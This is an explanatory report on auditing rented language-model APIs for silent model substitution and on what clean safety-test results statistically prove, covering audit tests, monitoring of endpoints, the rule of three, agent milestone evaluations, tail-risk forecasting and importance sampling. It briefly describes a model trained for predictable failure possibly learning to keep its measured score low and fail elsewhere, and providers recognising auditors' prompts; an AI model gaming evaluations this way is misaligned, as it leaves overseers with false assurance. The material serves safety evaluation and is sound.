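Here a and a′ are two answers from the endpoint to the same prompt, and b and b′ are two from the trusted copy. E is an average over such pairs, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To check whether a larger D could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates D each time. If the original D is larger than 95 percent of the recalculated values, the tester concludes that the models differ.

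In simulations, this test detected compression and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, but it detected a halving of precision from 32 to 16 bits much less often. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. Some differed as much as a different model would. The test can't show whether a provider compressed the model, misconfigured it or replaced it. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of that company's endpoints passed. The researchers disclosed this connection and say they kept the results from every provider until publication.

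### Providers that substitute only some answers

A dishonest provider could send only one request in ten to a cheaper model, or recognise an auditor's prompts and answer those with the model it claims to offer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a test that uses ordinary-looking prompts and needs only one answer to each.

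Honest providers make detection harder, because they choose different temperatures, add default instructions or penalise repetition, usually without documenting it. All of these choices change the text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate such choices from substitution by scoring how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = Σ<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σ<sub>t</sub>σ<sub>t</sub>²)

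For the token at position t, s<sub>t</sub> is its surprise (minus the logarithm of its probability), H<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise under the model at that point, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance of the surprise. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. If the provider has substituted another model, some individual answers remain very surprising after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

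The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent across the 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, mostly from the providers' own documentation. The researchers also simulated audits of 200 requests in which a substitute answered one in ten. The method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. The researchers tried adapted versions of the two older tests only on short answers, and these detected no substitutions after allowing for the same range of honest settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

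The three weak results all involved the previous release of the same model. Detection fell to 33 and 42 percent on short answers, and in one case with longer answers it stayed at or below 7 percent however many requests the auditors sent. So if the retailer's system accidentally went back from version 3.2 to version 3.1, the audit could miss it. The audit could also miss a compressed copy, since Mei and colleagues count some compression as legitimate. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial models.

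Some unofficial resellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, and found their addresses in the code behind 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services by comparing answers to specially written questions with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent through the official API but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a comparison can support a suspicion but can't prove which model answered or what the seller intended, and they don't extend the failure rate to the other 14 services.

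### Watching for silent changes

A customer without access to a model's weights can still compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages over successive days and looked for changes much larger than the usual variation.

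The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected models with openly published weights. They asked some of the providers about earlier cases. Two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly, and two didn't reply. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. But only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on a large API marketplace returned these probabilities.

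For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, small rounding differences make the answer vary between runs. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two answers still appears. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was the Mistral redirection in Together AI's changelog, and nobody has confirmed the other seven. The researchers found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched.

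These alarms cost little to run but don't show what changed or whether it matters, so a sensible response is to rerun the 3,000 safety prompts. The retailer has to check its own side separately, by comparing hashes of the instructions, tool settings and policy files, because a one-letter request to the rented model won't show that somebody has connected the refund tool or loaded a new returns policy.

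### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What the retailer gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version name | A promise that the model will stay the same | The retailer can't see whether the provider keeps the promise |
| Signed responses | A statement of the version behind each answer, which the provider can't later deny | The provider can sign a false statement |
| Trusted hardware | Evidence from the machine about which software and weights it ran | The provider must adopt it, and the hardware must be secure |
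| Repeated reference tests | A check that needs no cooperation | It can miss small or partial changes, and a provider may recognise the test |

Using a fixed version name is the obvious first step, because it takes almost no effort and prevents ordinary updates from reaching customers unannounced. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints in their 2025 study, which is fairly encouraging for at least one large provider. But providers withdraw old versions, and in 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, so a retailer that uses a fixed version still has to plan for its replacement.

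Signed responses would help most in a dispute. If each answer carried a signed list of hashes for the weights, instructions and settings, the retailer could later show what the provider had claimed. Trusted hardware would make that claim much harder to fake. Cai and colleagues see it as a promising route to proof, despite drawbacks in performance and adoption. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer are far slower. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

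For most retailers today, the practical choice is a fixed version name backed by frequent reference tests. The retailer should collect its reference answers when it runs the safety test, using the same endpoint and settings. If it waits until launch day, it can show that the assistant hasn't changed since launch, but the safety test's 3,000 prompts may have gone to a different version.

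## What a test without failures proves

Suppose the retailer has confirmed that the assistant it plans to launch is the exact version that passed all 3,000 safety prompts. The assistant may still fail. If it gave a dangerous answer to one request in 5,000, it would pass all 3,000 prompts more often than not. But a clean result does make high failure rates implausible.

### Deriving the bound

Let p be the assistant's failure probability, meaning the chance that one request, out of all those it might receive, ends in a defined failure such as dangerous product advice. The assistant passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks as p grows. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

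(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Regulators require drug safety specialists to use it when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

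After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At ten million requests a month, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 10,000 failures a month. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and fewer than one in a million would take about three million.

Finding no failures in a small test rules out much less than finding none in a large one. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, describes a check in which an evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components. The paper reports this as an upper limit of 13.9 percent and warns against reading it as proof that the evaluator has no false positives. Reporting the limit requires no extra testing and is far more informative than reporting "no failures found".

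The next table gives the chance that the assistant passes all 3,000 tests at various true failure probabilities.

| True failure probability | Failures in ten million requests | Chance of 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 0.2 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 74 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 97 percent |
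| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.7 percent |

The test is good at exposing an assistant that fails once in 500 requests, but it can barely distinguish one that gives ten dangerous answers a month from one that gives a hundred, because both would almost certainly pass.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to answer critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless. Kaur calculates how far a clean run of 520 prompts should shift the odds from a given failure rate towards half that rate. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the odds shift by a factor of almost 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3. A benchmark of that size is therefore strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. The largest of the eight published test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, so even a perfect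 score on it could not support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000.

### What the 95 percent means

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If many developers each ran 3,000 tests on an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 requests, about 95 percent of them would see at least one failure. The rest would see none and announce a bound that is slightly too low.

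The chance that this assistant's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 depends on what assistants are like in general as well as on its test results, so a clean result doesn't by itself make that chance 95 percent. Suppose that out of 1,000 assistants, 990 fail once in 900 requests on average and ten almost never fail. About 35 of the 990 would pass 3,000 tests by luck, and the ten good ones would pass too. So about 35 of the 45 assistants with clean results, or 78 percent, would have a failure probability above 1 in 1,000. If good assistants were common, nearly all the clean results would belong to them.

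The figure of 10,000 failures a month is roughly the most that the test leaves plausible at this level of confidence, not a prediction, and the true number could be zero. A bound can also be calculated when a test has failures. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the 95 percent bound would rise to about 1 in 630, so a developer who discards a failed prompt as an anomaly gains little and makes the calculation invalid.

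Reporting only the best of several tests also invalidates the calculation. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 requests and the developer runs five separate sets of 3,000 prompts, the chance that at least one set has no failures is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single set.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula multiplies the chances of passing each test, which is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about another. Test writers often produce many prompts by varying a template. Suppose the 3,000 prompts came from 120 templates with 25 variants each. If the assistant handles all variants of a template alike, the developer has effectively run only 120 tests, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40.

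In practice, the variants usually differ somewhat in their results. A standard correction divides the number of tests by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 300. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for rare events. Clustering still always weakens the evidence, because it makes a lucky clean run more likely.

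*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, used 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts, repeated across eight model variants and three sets of conditions. The researchers calculated that these responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, so their published error margins were less than half as wide as they should have been. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found related prompts in widely used benchmarks.

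Kaur gives two more cases where the count of tests misleads. An expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out only one trial. And when Anthropic tested Claude 2, it sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a harmful answer. It did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, although a customer would want to know how often that happens.

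The second assumption is that the test inputs come from the operational profile, which is the range of inputs the system meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose every test prompt is a single message, but one customer request in ten comes late in a long conversation, and the assistant fails on one in 50 of those. That produces 20,000 failures a month, twice the supposed maximum, and no number of single-message tests would reveal them. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one range of inputs places no limit on failures in another unless something links the two. Prompts written to provoke failures may well be harder than ordinary requests, which would make the bound higher than necessary, but the developer would have to show this.

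The version must also stay fixed throughout the test. If the developer edits the assistant's instructions after 2,000 prompts, only the remaining 1,000 test the current version, and these give a bound of about 1 in 330. A more common mistake is to run the prompts, retrain the model on the ones it failed, and run the same prompts again. The second run will probably have no failures, but that mainly shows that the retraining worked on those prompts. To get a valid bound, the developer needs fresh prompts that were not used in the retraining.

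Finally, the judge must be correct. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) separates a model's true failure rate from the rate that an imperfect judge reports. The two are related by:

reported rate = p × (share of failures that the judge catches) + (1 − p) × (share of good answers that it wrongly flags)

If the judge catches 60 percent of dangerous answers and never flags a good one, 3,000 clean verdicts give an upper bound of about 1 in 600 on the rate of dangerous answers. A judge that passes every answer in Polish, like judge 4 described earlier, gives no bound for Polish customers, and adding more Polish prompts doesn't help.

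### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at a NASA research centre, considers software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's control program. Engineers may require such a system to have no more than a one in a billion (10<sup>−9</sup>) chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this standard fails about once every 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

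| Copies on test | Average wait in hours | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 114,155 |
| 100 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 114 |

They add that testers can rarely run more than ten such systems at once because of the cost. The table also understates the time needed, since one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the requirement would take a failure-free run about three times as long, or more than three million years on one copy.

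A flight computer is hard to test partly because it receives many inputs. At ten inputs a second, the requirement allows fewer than three failures in 10<sup>15</sup> inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that received one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second.

The assistant is much easier to test than the aircraft. If an answer takes two seconds and the developer runs 100 copies in parallel, three million prompts take about 17 hours. Checking the answers takes far longer. At one minute each, a person would need 50,000 hours, or close to 30 years of full-time work. Butler and Finelli noticed that checking the output of ordinary software also often takes longer than producing it. A developer who wants three million tests will almost certainly use another model as the judge, and the claim will depend heavily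 on how rarely that judge misses a failure.

### Why repairs and backups did not rescue the claim

When a program fails in testing, developers find the cause, repair it and test again, and the gaps between failures usually get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those gaps and uses it to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. If the curve could be trusted far beyond the data, it might replace most of the million years of testing.

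Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They extended the curve down to the level needed for a mission with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and found that the developers would have to remove 23 faults. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, so finding that one fault would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve is exactly right at failure rates that nobody has measured.

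*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same slowdown at much more modest levels of reliability. In data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one removes less of the remaining risk. They cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

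A repair can also introduce a new fault. To rule this out, the developer has to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which brings back the original problem. The growth models are probably an even poorer fit for a language model, because retraining it to correct one answer changes parameters that also affect many other answers.

Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, this gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million for an hour's operation. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

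Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, ran them on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A retailer that has a second language model check its assistant's answers should expect a similar overlap. The checker will catch some mistakes, but multiplying the two models' failure rates would probably make the combination look far safer than it is.

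### How much belief a clean run can add

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask directly how likely the system is to keep working. They used the Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and the system has run for a time t₀ without one. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, represented by one standard mathematical form of ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

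t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the next 1,000 have an even chance of being failure-free too. An observer who wants an even chance that the system will run for a billion more hours without failing must first see it run that long without a failure.

The same formula works for requests as well as hours. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the retailer would have a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 3,000 requests without one, and a 0.03 percent chance of getting through a month of ten million requests. The retailer may have good reasons to be more optimistic, but they have to come from something other than the 3,000 tests.

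An observer who starts with stronger beliefs can reach stronger conclusions. But suppose the observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and can test it for only 1,000. The observer must already almost believe this before the test begins, because the test adds very little evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked what could justify such a strong belief, and found that each possible justification had limits. If a development method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, an observer who knows nothing else should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. That is encouraging but far from near-certainty, and the next project may differ from the first ten. A mathematical proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Combining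 several kinds of evidence helps, and evidence from earlier use can shorten the testing. They still expected the combined evidence to fall well short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

They argued that even if engineers built software this reliable, nobody would know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They didn't claim that building it was impossible, and they didn't dismiss the requirement as excessive. With 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours still means about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

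The aviation guidance of the time acknowledged that no available method could establish such figures for software, and called for good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this was an insufficient substitute. One remedy they discuss is to design the wider system to depend less on the software. British nuclear guidance, for example, did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection. The retailer could similarly use a short, conventional program to block any refund above a fixed amount, even if the assistant approves it.

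Many later readers took the article to have set a fixed ceiling, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which no claim could be justified. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had said nothing of the kind. Evidence supports pairs, each made up of a claim and a level of confidence in it. The 3,000 clean tests, for example, support all of these:

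| Claim about the failure probability | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 650 | 99 percent |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent |
| Below 1 in 4,300 | 50 percent |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 26 percent |

The achievable pairs depend on the system, the budget and what engineers already know about similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to apply the same limits to a nuclear protection system, which may consist of a few lines of code, and to air traffic control, which involves a huge network of interacting programs. They also rejected using their argument to defend certification without numbers. If the calculation shows limited grounds for confidence before launch, they regard that as useful information for whoever has to decide.

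Cheaper computers allowed engineers to simulate far more tests than in 1990, and doubts about the testing equipment and the judge became more important than the number of tests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant's judge cannot recognise one type of dangerous answer. Three million verdicts without a failure would be little better evidence about that type than 300,000, because both leave the same 10 percent chance that the judge cannot recognise it.

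### Clean results for agents

An agent often needs to complete several steps to cause harm, and it may get many chances to do so. Complete successes are so rare that testing the whole task would reveal little. Evaluators therefore divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and let it try several times. In these tests, success is the harmful event, so the reassuring result is a "clean sheet" on which every attempt failed.

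In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) investigated what a test proves when the agent never succeeds in it but can keep trying after release. Their example was a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini models attempted a task with four milestones and failed all ten attempts at each milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts such an agent could make after release with 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1 percent. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so completing the task takes at least four attempts.

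How much a test without failures proves depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Such a test supports the 1 percent limit for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

The agent failed all 40 of its attempts at the milestones. If it succeeded 8.8 percent of the time, 40 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5 percent. Its chances of success at the four milestones may differ, but given this record, their product is largest when each is 8.8 percent. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.00006.

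An agent that loses everything after a failure needs four consecutive successes. In 169 attempts, such a run can begin at any of the first 166, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.00006, which is just under 1 percent. (A more exact calculation by computer raises the limit to 185 attempts.)

An agent that keeps its progress also needs four successes, but they can come on any of its attempts. There are 210 ways to choose four attempts out of 10, and nearly 33 million ways to choose four out of 169. If each attempt has an 8.8 percent chance of success, the agent's chance of finishing is about 0.8 percent after 10 attempts and 1.2 percent after 11. After 169 attempts, it would almost certainly have finished.

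More testing helps much more in the first case than in the second:

| Failed attempts at each milestone in the test | Attempts covered if a failure erases all progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

The retailer can influence which column applies. Suppose a fraudster needs four steps to make the assistant send a refund to the wrong account. If the assistant forgets everything between sessions and nothing else has changed, the fraudster has to start again each session. But if the first step changed the address on a customer's account, that change remains after the assistant's memory is cleared, and the fraudster keeps that progress. An evaluator who knows only that the memory is cleared could easily use the wrong column.

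Both columns rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than from the prepared starting point in the test, whatever has happened before. The milestone test doesn't check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if its own work leaves it better placed than the evaluators' prepared start would. The calculation also leaves out any route to the goal that skips a milestone. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task, which gives some reason for concern in practice.

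A shared cause can break the assumption of independence even if the agent doesn't learn. Suppose a harmful task has two steps, the agent keeps its progress between attempts, and both steps need a password that someone has left readable on 5 percent of machines. Tested separately on fresh machines, each step succeeds 5 percent of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives a 0.25 percent chance of completing the task in two attempts. But on any machine where the first step works, the second works too, so the real chance is 5 percent, 20 times the estimate.

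## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The calculations so far use only whether the system failed each test. But a language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that drew a safe answer in a test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a dangerous one, and two prompts that both drew safe answers can carry very different risks. Several research groups now try to measure these probabilities and use them to reason about failures that no test has produced.

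The simplest way to learn more from a prompt is to send it many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) did this with about 90 safety prompts and found that models with similar scores after three answers per prompt could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them over 10,000 random answers per request.

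Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never fails. The judge can't have made mistakes that often on every model, though, because Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9 percent.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, use such probabilities to forecast what a much larger set of queries will bring. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They turn it into a score:

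ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones, and a higher score means a riskier query. They then take the ten highest scores and estimate for each the fraction S of all queries that would score higher. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. They fit a straight line through the ten points:

log S = aψ + b

Here a is the slope of the line and b its intercept. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, those values follow one of three patterns, and one of the three, the Gumbel, gives a line of this kind. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score and turn it back into a probability:

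ψ<sub>n</sub> = −(log n + b)/a, and p<sub>n</sub> = exp(−exp(−ψ<sub>n</sub>))

Suppose the developer sends the assistant 1,000 product-advice prompts and sees no failures. The developer estimates that the riskiest prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a dangerous answer and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in a million chance. If the eight prompts ranked between them fall on the line connecting these two, a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.52.

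| Queries (n) | Score (ψ<sub>n</sub>) | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Adding up the risk from all queries along the same line gives a forecast of about 13 dangerous answers in ten million requests. The zero-failure upper bound from 1,000 tests is 30,000. The forecast is much lower because it uses the measured probabilities and assumes that the line continues far beyond them.

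### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, meant to elicit instructions for making it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the queries as the test and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86 percent of the time.

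The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these trials measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without drawing any answers. This takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller trial, the researchers drew at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, which is encouraging because the keyword measure is closer to what a developer cares about.

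However, every query about a substance came from the same generator, and the larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. The retailer would be extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to ten million requests a month, a factor of 10,000.

### A forecast that was too low for eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labeled "toxic". They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

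They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance in which prompts land in the test, which with ten points tends to push the forecast up. The second is curvature. If the true relationship is curved, a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. The third is a kind of input too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, which always makes the forecast too low.

The third source is the most troubling for the retailer. Suppose one request in 5,000 comes from a tradesman asking about industrial cleaners, and the assistant handles these badly. A test of 1,000 typical requests has an 82 percent chance of containing none of them, while ten million requests would contain about 2,000. If the test contains none, the ten highest scores would all come from household questions, and they might fit a straight line very well. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if scores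 on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no method can forecast the rare failures from the common inputs alone.

They propose to change the model instead, by training it until the line predicts its worst scores. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a small model must guard a password, but by a factor of only 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where they used a gentler version of the training. A model trained this way might also learn to keep its measured score low and fail somewhere else, such as later in the reply. They checked for this in the password game and found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies, whereas the model without this training had leaked the password in 388.

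### Importance sampling

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each query, and plain sampling is slow when that probability is tiny. To see ten failures of a kind that occurs once in a million answers, a tester needs about ten million answers. Importance sampling draws the answers from a second model that fails more often and corrects for the difference:

estimate = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> F(y<sub>i</sub>) · P(y<sub>i</sub>)/Q(y<sub>i</sub>)

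N is the number of answers, and y<sub>i</sub> is the i-th answer. F is 1 if the judge counts the answer as a failure and 0 if not. P is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer, and Q is the probability that the second model does.

Suppose the assistant gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million times, and the second model gives it once in ten. A hundred answers from the second model will include about ten failures. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimate is about 1 in a million, which matches the assistant's actual rate.

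If the assistant gives another dangerous answer equally often, but the second model gives it only once in 100 million times, nearly every run will miss it and produce an estimate of half the true probability. The rare run that finds it will count it as 100 failures, which gives an estimate that the assistant fails every time. The estimates would still average to the true probability over endless runs, but real tests have a limited number. Most of the research effort therefore goes into building a second model that fails often and in the same ways as the assistant.

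Angell and colleagues make the model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison is rough at that level because the reference values came from 10,000 plainly sampled answers, which would contain about one such failure.

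They also had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways that were not designed to trick the target. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when a customer phrases the same request differently.

The steering vector requires examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if it is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid the need for examples by training the second model on a signal related to the failure. For example, if the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the signal might reward using the delete command. A penalty during training keeps the second model close to the original, so that it doesn't settle on one odd way of failing.

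Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Such events are harmless, but their true probabilities can be calculated down to one in a billion because the model computes a probability for every possible next word at each step. For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 percent of runs. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the time to train the second model, the method reduced computing time more than 800-fold. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of runs came within a factor of about 16.

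The savings shrank for events that required three words to appear. The largest saving in computing time was 35-fold when the words had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the more common combinations, the training took more computing time than it saved. This matters because a real failure, such as an agent's unauthorised refund, looks more like a combination of steps than a single word. Yang and colleagues also warn that their training checks can't detect a type of failure that the second model never produces.

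*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative method that starts from a text and changes it step by step, favouring changes that bring it closer to the rare event. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events with somewhat more computation, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

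Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately unlikely ones. A tester generates many cases, keeps the 10 percent closest to failure, generates new cases similar to those, and selects the closest 10 percent again. If it takes five stages to reach actual failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes roughly 100,000 samples, at 20,000 per stage, compared with ten million for a plain estimate with a 10 percent error.

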